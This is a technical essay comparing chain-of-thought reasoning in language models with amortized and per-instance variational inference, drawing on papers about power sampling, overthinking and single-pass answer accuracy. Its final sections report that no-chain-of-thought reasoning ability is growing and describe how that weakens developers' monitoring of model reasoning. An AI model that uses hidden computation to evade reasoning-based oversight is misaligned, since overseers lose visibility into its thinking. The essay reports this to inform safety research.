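
Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, interpret this formula in terms of a latent-variable model, in which the probability of a chain given the question, $p(z|x)$, is the prior and $p(y|x,z)$ is the likelihood. In one of their examples, $x$ is the phrase "A deeply moving storyline", $z$ is the remark that the review expresses personal feelings, and $y$ is the label "subjective". They point out that such a model is useful when $p(y|x)$ is harder to learn than the prior and the likelihood, because the chain then breaks a difficult inference into easier ones.

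Nobody can add up all possible chains, but it's easy to sample some. A widely used method called self-consistency samples several chains and returns the most common answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes this as approximately summing over chains at test time.

The sum differs from the probability that the model gives to $y$ when it has to answer at once, which we write as $d(y|x)$. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing the two, and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives them different symbols for the same reason.

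A model's direct and reasoned answers can disagree without violating any law of probability. A model that predicts the next token defines a single consistent distribution over whole strings. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) shows this by counting the free probabilities that the model's predictions supply, which are exactly as many as such a distribution needs. But a question followed immediately by an answer is one string, and a question followed by a chain and then an answer is another, so the same distribution can make an answer likely in one and unlikely in the other. We therefore can't expect consistency alone to close the gap.

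### Where a literal amortization gap occurs

The latent-variable view does contain an amortization gap in the strict sense, but in a different place. Given a question $x$ and its correct answer $y$, Bayes' rule gives a posterior $p(z|x,y)$ over the chains $z$ that could have led to that answer. Sampling from this posterior is intractable, so Hu and colleagues train a second copy of the language model to do it, using a reward that teaches the copy to produce each chain in proportion to its posterior probability. In a simpler demonstration, they taught a model to draw random integers uniformly, and its divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

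Zhou and colleagues also train a language model $q(z|x,y)$ to write chains for a question when given a hint about the answer. The identity for the ELBO carries over directly:

$$\log p(y|x) = \text{ELBO} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|x,y)\big).$$

Here $q$ is an encoder that uses the same weights for every question, so it can miss the best distribution over chains for a particular question. The resulting loss is an amortization gap. But this encoder generates entire chains, over hundreds or thousands of passes, and the formula doesn't include the direct answer.

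To say something about a single pass, we need a different mapping, in which the direct answer takes the place of the encoder's output:

| Variational inference | Chain as the latent variable | Direct answer as the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Question, often with its answer | Question |
| Latent variable | Chain of thought | Answer |
| Model | Probability of chain and answer, given the question | No separate model |
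| Posterior | Chains that could have led to the answer | Disputed |
| Encoder | Language model trained to write such chains | Language model answering at once |
| Per-instance optimum | Best distribution over chains for this question | Answers after extended reasoning, as a stand-in |
| Objective | ELBO | Disputed |

The right-hand column describes the single-pass shortfall, though two of its entries are disputed and its optimum is only a stand-in. The middle column is complete but describes the wrong quantity.

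### A question with two chains

An invented example shows what happens if we go ahead anyway. Suppose a model can reason about a question in only two ways. It writes chain A with probability 0.7, and then answers correctly 95% of the time. It writes chain B with probability 0.3, and then answers correctly 20% of the time. With reasoning, the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. When the model has to answer at once, the probability is 0.40.

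We can split the loss of the direct answer as Cremer and colleagues split the inference gap:

$$\underbrace{-\log d(y^*|x)}_{\text{loss of the direct answer}} = \underbrace{-\log p(y^*|x)}_{\text{loss after reasoning}} + \underbrace{\log p(y^*|x) - \log d(y^*|x)}_{\text{single-pass shortfall}}.$$

The direct answer loses 0.92 nats, and the answer after reasoning loses 0.32. The shortfall is the difference, 0.59 nats (computed before rounding).

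The shortfall so far resembles an amortization gap, but it can also be negative. Suppose that the direct answer is right with probability 0.80 instead. This could easily happen, because a direct answer may avoid chain B, the bad line of argument that the model follows 30% of the time. The shortfall is then $\log(0.725/0.80)$, or −0.10 nats. An amortization gap can't be negative because it is measured against an optimum, whereas reasoning isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

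We can see the difference more generally by letting $t$ be the true distribution of the answer, which may itself be uncertain. The average shortfall is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t\,\|\,d(y|x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(t\,\|\,p(y|x)\big).$$

Like the amortization gap, this is a difference between two divergences that involve the same target, but the arguments of each divergence are in the opposite order. The subtracted term in variational inference is the smallest divergence that the family allows, whereas here it is the model's error after reasoning, which may not be the smallest possible.

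One possible repair is to use the KL divergence from the reasoned distribution to the direct one, $\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,d(y|x))$, which is never negative. If the question has only two possible answers, the two measures compare as follows:

| Direct probability of the correct answer | Shortfall (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 0.725 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
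| 0.95 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

The divergence measures disagreement with the reasoned answer, not error, since it is greater for a direct answer that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right 40% of the time. Disagreement and error match on average only if the reasoned distribution is the true one, so that $t$ equals $p(y|x)$ and the second term in the difference above disappears.

Another fix is to compare the direct answer with the answer the model gives after the best possible chain, counting an empty chain as an option. This also prevents the gap from being negative. But a chain that simply asserts the correct answer would probably bring that answer's probability close to 1. Choosing that chain requires already knowing the answer, so the comparison wouldn't measure what the model can work out.

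Even the plain shortfall depends on how we score the reasoning. If we sample one chain at a time, score the answer that follows it and average the losses, we get 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.52 nats instead of 0.32. The extra 0.20 is an inference gap, the amount by which the ELBO falls below $\log p(y^*|x)$ when the model writes its chains without any hint about the answer. Zhou and colleagues show that averaging the probabilities over more chains before taking the logarithm tightens the bound. With two chains per question, the loss falls from 0.52 to 0.40. An experimenter who samples only one chain per question will therefore report a smaller shortfall than the formula with $p(y|x)$ gives.

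### What fixes the true posterior?

In a variational autoencoder, the prior and the decoder define the posterior, whatever the encoder outputs. A language model has no generative model separate from its encoder. The same weights produce the direct answer, the chain of thought and the answer that follows it. Bayes' rule doesn't require the direct answer to match the distribution of answers given after a chain of thought. Further training that improves the direct answers may also change the chains.

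The shared weights are a smaller problem than they seem. Researchers also train an autoencoder's encoder and decoder together, but they measure the gap after training, when the weights are fixed. We can do the same with a language model. This gives us two stable distributions to compare, though the one the model reaches by reasoning isn't necessarily correct.

A language model can also be divided into an encoder and a decoder, and *ReGuLaR* (2026) does this for a model that reasons in internal states instead of written tokens. The encoder produces these states, the decoder turns them into tokens, and both are trained with an ELBO. The posterior is then well defined, but it is over reasoning states, so this is another version of the case in the table's middle column.

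The best reply is to choose tasks in which something outside the network determines the right answer. Young's neural processes meet this condition because a Gaussian process has an exact prediction that doesn't depend on the network approximating it. *Why think step by step?* (2023) does the same for language models by training them on variables with known probabilities. When two variables had often appeared together in training, the models' direct estimates of one given the other matched the true conditional probabilities almost perfectly.

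Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, apply this idea to existing language models. They showed seven models a series of 20 to 60 letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The optimal rule is to add 1 for one target letter, subtract 1 for the other, and look at the sign of the total. At the last letter of each trial, they had the model answer twice from the same history, once directly and once after reasoning.

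The direct answers were about as good as guessing. Their average loss stayed near 0.69 nats, the loss from giving both letters a probability of one half, and was above that level in all but the two conditions with the largest relative difference between the counts. Reasoning lowered the loss at every length and every relative difference. Xue and colleagues also found that the last few letters had far too much influence on the direct answers, whereas the optimal rule gives every letter the same weight. After reasoning, the weights were nearly equal.

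The models used at most 12 billion parameters for each token, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Some also used different sampling settings in the two modes. Still, there is no doubt about the correct answer or about which mode came closer to it. This approach gives up the idea of a posterior that belongs to the model. It measures two errors against the truth, and their difference can still be negative on some questions.

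### What is the objective?

An encoder and a per-instance optimizer have the same objective, the ELBO, but it's unclear what objective a language model's direct and reasoned answers share. The first stage of training rewards the model for predicting text, and later stages may reward correct answers or answers that people like. Even training for correct answers can have an unexpected objective. Zhou and colleagues show that two common methods implicitly give each question a weight that grows with the model's accuracy on it, which favors easy questions.

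According to Millidge's essay, with unlimited computation a direct optimizer finds the best solution to a problem, while an amortized optimizer finds the best prediction of the solutions in its dataset. These can differ a lot. If someone asks a model trained on internet text for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment, better text prediction yields a better imitation of present-day people speculating about the solution. Common misconceptions are a simpler case, because when most texts answer a question wrongly, the wrong answer is the best text prediction. If the model then corrects that answer by reasoning, it moves toward the truth but away from the optimum of its original objective, so its direct answer had no shortfall by that objective.

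The reasoning itself also has more than one proposed target. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete output, chain and answer together, to a power and renormalizes, so that likely outputs become even likelier. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that this makes different derivations of the same answer compete. They propose first adding up the probabilities of all the chains that reach the same answer, then raising each answer's total to a power.

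The choice can reverse the result. Suppose six chains, each with probability 0.1, lead to the right answer, and one chain with probability 0.4 leads to a wrong one. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time. Squaring the totals for the two answers raises this to 69%, while squaring the probability of each complete output lowers it to 27%. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses another rule, picking the answer with the highest estimated probability after adjusting for the length of the text.

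Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe reasoning at inference time as inference under a limited budget that aims to maximize an evaluation metric. Whoever measures the shortfall then chooses the metric and the budget, and the shortfall is always relative to both. In the example with chains A and B, the shortfall of the direct answer at 0.40 is 0.59 nats if the model gets one chain. If the model can sample many chains and take a majority vote between two possible answers, the correct one almost always wins, and the shortfall approaches 0.92 nats. On a question where reasoning is right only 45% of the time, the same vote would almost always pick the wrong answer.

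Choosing a metric makes the shortfall measurable, but the result is a weaker notion than the amortization gap. In variational inference, the method defines the objective, so it doesn't depend on who measures the gap. Choosing a metric also doesn't establish whether extended reasoning optimizes any objective.

### Both answers start from the same prompt

Missing information, one of the four causes of the gap in autoencoders, is at least partly absent in language models. In Margossian and Blei's hidden Markov model, it gives equal inputs different optima. If the same were true of language models, no function of the prompt could do what reasoning does.

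But reasoning starts from the same prompt as the direct answer and receives nothing else, unless the model can use tools such as a search engine. The model samples its chains of reasoning at random, so two runs may differ, but the distribution of answers over many runs depends only on the prompt, the weights and the sampling settings. A well-defined function therefore takes each prompt to its distribution of reasoned answers, so the shortfall can't be due to the lack of one. An ideal single-pass answerer would compute this function.

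The remaining explanations are that the function is too complicated for one pass, that training didn't find it, that it generalizes poorly to new prompts, or that the network receives the information but loses it between layers. The counting task rules out some versions of these. Every letter was in the context for both kinds of answer, and Xue and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can implement counting. They therefore conclude that the failure lies in what training has made directly available. They leave open whether more learning could make counting directly available too, and call this "the amortization question proper".

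## Is extended reasoning a form of per-instance optimization?

Like per-instance optimization, extended reasoning does new computation for each question. But the same trained network generates every token of the reasoning chain, using weights shared across all questions, so each step is itself amortized. The model also doesn't ordinarily calculate whether a step in an unfinished chain helped, and nothing guarantees that the next token will bring it closer to the right answer. By contrast, an optimizer working on the ELBO can calculate whether a change helped, and with an exact gradient and a small enough step, it never lowers the ELBO.

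The number of steps a method takes doesn't determine whether it is per-instance optimization. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) notes that per-instance optimization could in theory take a single step. A method can also take many steps and still be partly or wholly learned, as two hybrids from variational inference show.

### Encoders that refine their first guess

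Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, let the encoder make a first guess and then improve it by gradient ascent. With $\lambda$ for the parameters of $q$, such as its mean and variance, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The encoder takes the input $x$ and outputs a starting point $\lambda_0$.
2. Gradient ascent on the ELBO for this input improves the guess $K$ times, with $\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_k)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
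3. The decoder's weights change so as to raise the ELBO at the final point $\lambda_K$.
4. The encoder's weights change so as to raise the same final ELBO, which requires working out how $\lambda_K$ depends on $\lambda_0$.

For a single gradient step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}(\lambda_1)}{d\lambda_0} = (I + \alpha H)\,\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_1),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the ELBO at $\lambda_0$. The encoder therefore learns where a search should start, which may not be the best guess if no search follows.

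One experiment used short sequences from a known generative model, for which the lowest achievable loss is about 19.63 nats. An encoder alone reached 21.77, and 20 gradient steps from a random start reached 22.33. Starting the 20 steps from the encoder's output reached 20.13, which removed about three quarters of the encoder's excess loss over the minimum. On questions and answers from Yahoo, an ordinary variational autoencoder made almost no use of its latent variable and had a perplexity of 62.5, slightly worse than the 61.6 of a language model without one. The semi-amortized version used its latent variable and reached 60.4.

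Refinement had limits even here. Taking more gradient steps at test time than in training brought no improvement. When Kim and colleagues didn't cap the size of the gradients, the encoder came to rely on the search and made poor first guesses. A language model rewarded only for the answers it gives after reasoning might similarly give poor direct answers, though this is only an analogy.

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, went further and replaced the gradient step itself with a learned one. A network $f$ with weights $\phi$ receives the current estimate and the gradient of the ELBO there, and outputs the next estimate:

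$$\lambda_{t+1} = f(\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_t),\, \lambda_t;\, \phi).$$

Gradient ascent is the special case in which $f$ adds a fixed multiple of the gradient. In another version, the network receives the errors used to compute the gradient, such as the difference between the image and its current reconstruction. If every input starts from the same $\lambda_0$, the errors at the first step depend only on $x$, so one step amounts to an ordinary encoder. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) calls ordinary encoders direct amortization and this method iterative amortization.

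On MNIST, the learned updates reached better estimates in fewer steps than conventional optimizers. They stayed stable for hundreds of steps, although Marino and colleagues trained them on only 16. Compared with a standard encoder, they lowered perplexity on news articles from 323 to 285, but improved results on MNIST by only 0.3 nats.

### A learned update without a score

A chain of thought resembles iterative amortized inference more than semi-amortized inference, because it too applies one learned network repeatedly to its own earlier output. A system that drafts an answer and then corrects it with an outside test, such as a proof checker, is closer to semi-amortized inference.

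The first half of the difficulty, that every step is amortized, therefore isn't serious. Every step of Marino's method is amortized too, and the sequence still gets close to the optimum for each input. The second half is more serious, because Marino's network receives the gradient or the errors at every step and a language model doesn't. The model can sometimes compensate by checking its own work. Suppose it is solving $x^2 + x = 12$ for a positive $x$ and tries 4. Substituting gives 20, and the excess of 8 serves as an error signal, so the model tries 3 and gets 12. Many questions offer no such test, for example when the model has to recall a fact or weigh several vague considerations.

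The signal matters because it lets later steps correct earlier mistakes. If a learned update halves the remaining error and adds a new error of at most 0.01, the error settles at 0.02 or less. But if each step in a chain has a 1% chance of a mistake that the model does not detect, the probability that the chain is still correct falls to 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100.

Training can make a transformer's chain of thought carry out per-instance optimization. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) analyzes transformers whose training target at each step of the chain is the next step of gradient descent. Ordinary language models aren't trained on such targets, so this result doesn't show what their chains do.

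### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A language model can also be used for per-instance inference in the full sense, with an explicit target and fresh computation for each question. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applies power sampling to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. The target, called the power distribution, gives each complete response a weight of $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is its probability under the model.

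Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the distribution of each token separately, while the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete responses. Suppose that a response starting with A can continue in only one way, with total probability 0.4, while one starting with B can continue in three ways, each with total probability 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so low-temperature sampling picks A 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses gives A the same 0.16 but B only 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the power distribution picks A 57% of the time. It favors a first token that leads to one very likely response over one that leads to several less likely responses.

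Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because the renormalization requires a sum over all possible responses. But the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard Markov chain Monte Carlo method, needs only the ratio of two probabilities. Karan and Du use it like this:

1. The model extends its response by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
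3. The algorithm accepts or rejects the rewrite at random, with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new versions are.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

If $x$ is the current text, $x'$ the rewrite, and $q(x'|x)$ the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the acceptance probability is

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x|x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x'|x)}\right\}.$$

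When the model proposes rewrites by ordinary sampling, this simplifies to the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$ raised to the power $\alpha - 1$, or 1 if that is smaller. With $\alpha = 4$, the value that worked best, the algorithm would then always accept a likelier rewrite but accept one that is half as likely only one time in eight. (In the experiments, the model proposed rewrites at a low temperature, which changes these numbers.)

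The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
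| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling scored 25 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH500, but lowering the temperature gained 19 points without any search. The search added about 6 more and generated almost nine times as many tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of rewriting attempts per block up to about ten, then leveled off.

In this algorithm, an ordinary chain of thought is only the first draft, like the encoder's output in a semi-amortized autoencoder, and the sampler then revises it for the specific question. Whether a chain counts as amortized therefore depends on what we compare it with. It involves extra computation for each question compared with a direct answer, but a learned function produces it quickly compared with Karan and Du's sampler.

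Their objective is the model's own probability for the text, not its correctness. Karan and Du point out that likelier responses tend to be better, but that maximizing likelihood isn't necessarily best. The previous section's objection also applies, since a single likely derivation of a wrong answer can beat many derivations of the right one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The sampler scored 13.75% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33% for taking the likeliest token each time, and 10% on the 2022 to 2024 problems, compared with 11.1%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. Repetitive text is often very likely under the model, so the search may have been finding high-probability text as intended.

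However, the method doesn't inherently need so much compute. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the heavy compute use to the random choice of positions, since the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution using many partial responses in parallel. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

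### Learning to write the chain

Hu and colleagues train a model to produce directly the kind of result that Karan and Du reach by a new search for each response. One of their training targets is the same kind of power distribution, applied to the next sentence of a text. At low temperatures, the trained GPT-2 XL wrote more likely sentences than the best search method they compared it with, but the two were about equal when they gave the search five times as much computation. *Proof Flow* (2024) describes this kind of training as moving the computation for Monte Carlo sampling from inference to training, so that all later uses share it.

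Hu and colleagues do the same for reasoning by training a copy of the model to sample chains of reasoning from the posterior. At test time this copy sees only the question. To judge whether a review was subjective, they sampled ten chains from it and took the majority answer. With ten labeled examples, accuracy was 71%, compared with 64% for a model trained to give the label directly. But with 50 examples the direct model was slightly ahead, at 90% against 88%.

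In another task, the model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that could handle only two at a time. Training covered expressions with three or four numbers. On new expressions with three numbers, the model was right 95% of the time after training with the new method and 72% after supervised training on worked solutions. With five numbers, accuracy fell to 41% and 13%, respectively. Poor generalization to new inputs is a typical weakness of amortized inference, though longer expressions also leave more room for mistakes. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves the model's inference but not its knowledge.

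In these experiments, an amortized procedure produces the chain. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably has a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which has the same main title as Karan and Du's work, cites growing evidence that such training concentrates a model's output on likely chains it could already write. If so, a reasoning model has partly learned in advance which lines of argument work, so it needs to search less on each question.

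### Answers that settle early

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, found that 52% to 88% of a chain's length comes after the answer is already recoverable from what the model has written. If the chain were a search, we might expect those later steps to keep improving the answer. Wang and Zhu tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B, on mathematics, science and programming problems.

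They cut each chain at 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of its length. From each cut, the model wrote eight new continuations, with no limit on the length of its reasoning. They counted the answer as recoverable if at least six of the eight were correct, or at least seven for the Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. In a separate test, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" at the cut to make the model answer immediately.

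The two tests gave very different results. For the 32B model with thinking on, cutting the reasoning at 10% left the answer recoverable on 70% of the 500 mathematics problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. On 208 problems, the answer was recoverable but the forced answer was wrong. Asked for $1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \dots + 99 - 100$, the model gave 50 instead of −50. Asked for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, where $f(x) = 2^x$, it gave 4, which is $f(f(1))$, instead of 256.

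Wang and Zhu conclude that the model "knows" the answer before it can state it. The first test can't establish this, because a model that keeps reasoning may work out the answer after the cut. On the mathematics problems, the new continuations were about as long as the rest of the original chain, and starting from nothing scored only 1.4 points lower than starting from the first 10%. For these problems, "recoverable" mostly means that the model can usually solve the problem. The early part of the chain mattered more on the science questions, where voting among eight complete chains written from scratch scored 14 to 20 points lower than Wang and Zhu's early-stopping method, which votes among continuations.

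The forced answers are better evidence about what remains to be computed, and they suggest that the middle of the chain contributes to the answer. The difference between the two tests shrank from 54 points at the 10% cut to less than 5 at 70%. Forced answers probably understate what the model has worked out, because the added words interrupt it in an unusual way and failures were more frequent with some wordings. But even if the last 30% of every chain were useless, this would only limit the comparison with optimization. Cremer and colleagues' optimizer stopped after ten checks without improvement, so it always spent its last thousand steps confirming that it had finished. Wasted steps at the end are evidence of a poor stopping rule, but the process can still be a search.

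### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning steps that make the answer worse are harder to reconcile with optimization. In Wang and Zhu's experiments, stopping early raised accuracy on mathematics by 1 to 5 points, with the largest gains for models in thinking mode. They examined 29 problems that the 8B model got right with early stopping but wrong with its full chain. In each, the full chain reached the correct answer and then replaced it. An optimizer that keeps the best point it has found can't end on a worse one, but a reasoning chain has no score to identify its best answer.

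*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy throughout the chain of reasoning. Six models each wrote 16 chains per question. About every 256 tokens, the model gave 16 answers based on the reasoning up to that point, with no further thinking. On average, 64% of the tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 points below the peak. Most of the later steps did not change accuracy.

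Both figures depend on picking each chain's peak in hindsight. With only 16 answers at each point, the measurements are noisy, so some peaks are luck and the highest measurement is too high on average. The drop was also much larger on GPQA (17 points) than on MATH500 (2 points). GPQA is multiple-choice, so a chain that wavers among four options can easily pass through the right one by chance. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against luck as the main explanation. In its tests, mostly on questions about images, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong final one on 24% of free-form questions but only 11% of multiple-choice ones. If the early correct answers were mostly guesses, the rate should have been higher on multiple-choice questions.

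They also calculate that stopping at the first correct answer would raise accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. This is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve, because the strategy requires the answer key and never stops at a wrong answer when a right one is available.

The clearest cases of harm come from tasks designed to produce it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. When asked to reason more, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% accuracy to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1 dropped further, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when the researchers sampled five chains per question and compared the shortest with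 the longest. In that comparison, confusion may have caused both the length and the error. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable. These are all older models, and the drops may differ in size for current ones.

A chain of reasoning can move away from a good first guess, as in another task where models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time when it didn't reason, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including a few other students with their actual grades in the prompt largely prevented this. The model could check its predictions against these examples, which gave it something close to the error signal that a chain ordinarily lacks.

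Longer reasoning doesn't usually do this kind of damage. Gema and colleagues found that the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned longer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the chain gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier work attributes this curve to errors that accumulate from step to step, as in the example with a 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake. The paper itself attributes the curve to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism through which the model looks back at earlier tokens.

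These results refute the strict comparison, in which every additional token improves the answer as a small gradient step improves the ELBO. They are compatible with a looser one, in which the chain is a sequence of learned updates that usually help. Learned updates aren't guaranteed to help in variational inference either, and Marino and colleagues had to show by experiment that theirs remained stable. The looser comparison can explain why reasoning helps on average, but it gives no reason to assume that a chain ends at the optimal answer to its question.

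## How much do models lose when they must answer at once, and why?

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, collected 907 easy competition math problems. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, answered 91% of them correctly when it could reason first and 45% when it had to answer immediately, a loss of about half its correct answers.

### Immediate answers to competition problems

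About 600 of the problems come from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school students, and most of the others come from Hungarian high-school competitions. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Another is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. When Greenblatt stated each problem five times, Opus 4.5, answering without reasoning, got the first right (the answer is 105) and the second wrong (the correct answer is 8).

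The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the next token had to be part of the answer. A number with several digits can still take more than one pass, but the model can't write out any working first. In the comparison run, Opus 4.5 had 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

A model that has seen a problem with its solution can recall the answer, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it is. Greenblatt first tried the MATH benchmark and past papers from two American high-school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of these problems directly, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty, which is good evidence that it was recalling the answers. On the new collection, success fell smoothly as the estimated difficulty rose. About 40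 of the new problems came from a competition held after the model's training data ended, and these showed a similar pattern. Greenblatt still suspects that most of the problems appear somewhere in the training data, though usually without the answer beside them, so the true figure for direct answers could be a little below 45%.

A percentage like this depends on how hard the collected problems happen to be. In a second post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt therefore converts the results into a time horizon, using a method from the evaluation group METR. If a problem takes a person $t$ minutes, the method assumes that the model's chance of success is

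$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with time. The horizon $h$ is the time at which the model succeeds half the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a horizon of 3.5 minutes, for instance, the model would solve a third of the problems that take a person 7 minutes. Greenblatt found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 without reasoning, and a doubling every nine months from earlier models to later ones.

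Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, this time with reasoning, estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, rather than timing people. He considers the estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer real measurements. If the model overestimates all the times by the same factor, the horizon is too long by that factor but the doubling time is still correct. Uneven errors would be worse because they could distort the doubling time too. The horizons of weaker models depend mostly on very short problems, and Greenblatt doubts that the estimates are very meaningful below half a minute.

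### Direct answers in 2026

At that rate, the horizon should have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went well beyond this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that the model answered 77% of 897 problems correctly at once, with no hidden reasoning tokens. The problems appear to come from Greenblatt's collection. The corresponding horizon is 15 or 24 minutes, depending on how one summarizes the fit.

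The post also estimates a horizon for a wider set of 31 short-answer benchmarks, but this estimate is much less certain. Astra scored so close to 100% on many of them that little of the curve was left to fit, and the raw estimate was two and a half hours. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks, with problems that take people 2 to 96 hours and an assumed score of zero, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Other assumptions about the missing benchmarks gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The post's overall guess of 15 to 40 minutes is plausible, but the result on the mathematics problems is firmer because it doesn't depend on made-up data.

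The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning, and a model that needs no written steps gives them less to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), reports that in the Institute's mathematics tests, Astra solved problems without writing out any steps that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no model the Institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. These times are also estimates, so they agree only roughly with the other measurement, but both put Astra several times above its predecessors.

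According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with better reasoning without a chain of thought.

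Texts often state a conclusion without the steps that lead to it, so a model that predicts the next word well has to reach many conclusions within one pass. In terms of variational inference, a lower perplexity suggests a better encoder, but perplexity alone isn't enough to tell whether the encoder is better because it can represent more functions or because training found a better function. Larger models usually predict text better and also have more layers.

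Astra may also have a different kind of advantage. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces the claim about a new architecture to a report in *The Information*. If the report is right, Astra performs more successive steps in one pass than an ordinary transformer with the same layers, and some of the jump in 2026 comes from this greater serial depth. Outsiders can't easily check this. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure how much serial computation an architecture allows without writing it out, as part of a proposal that companies disclose such information.

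### What can a fixed number of layers compute?

Theorists answer this by comparing a transformer to a circuit made of simple gates. Each gate takes any number of bits and outputs a single bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

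The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These are the problems that a huge team could solve in a fixed number of rounds if each member did one very simple job per round and passed the result on.

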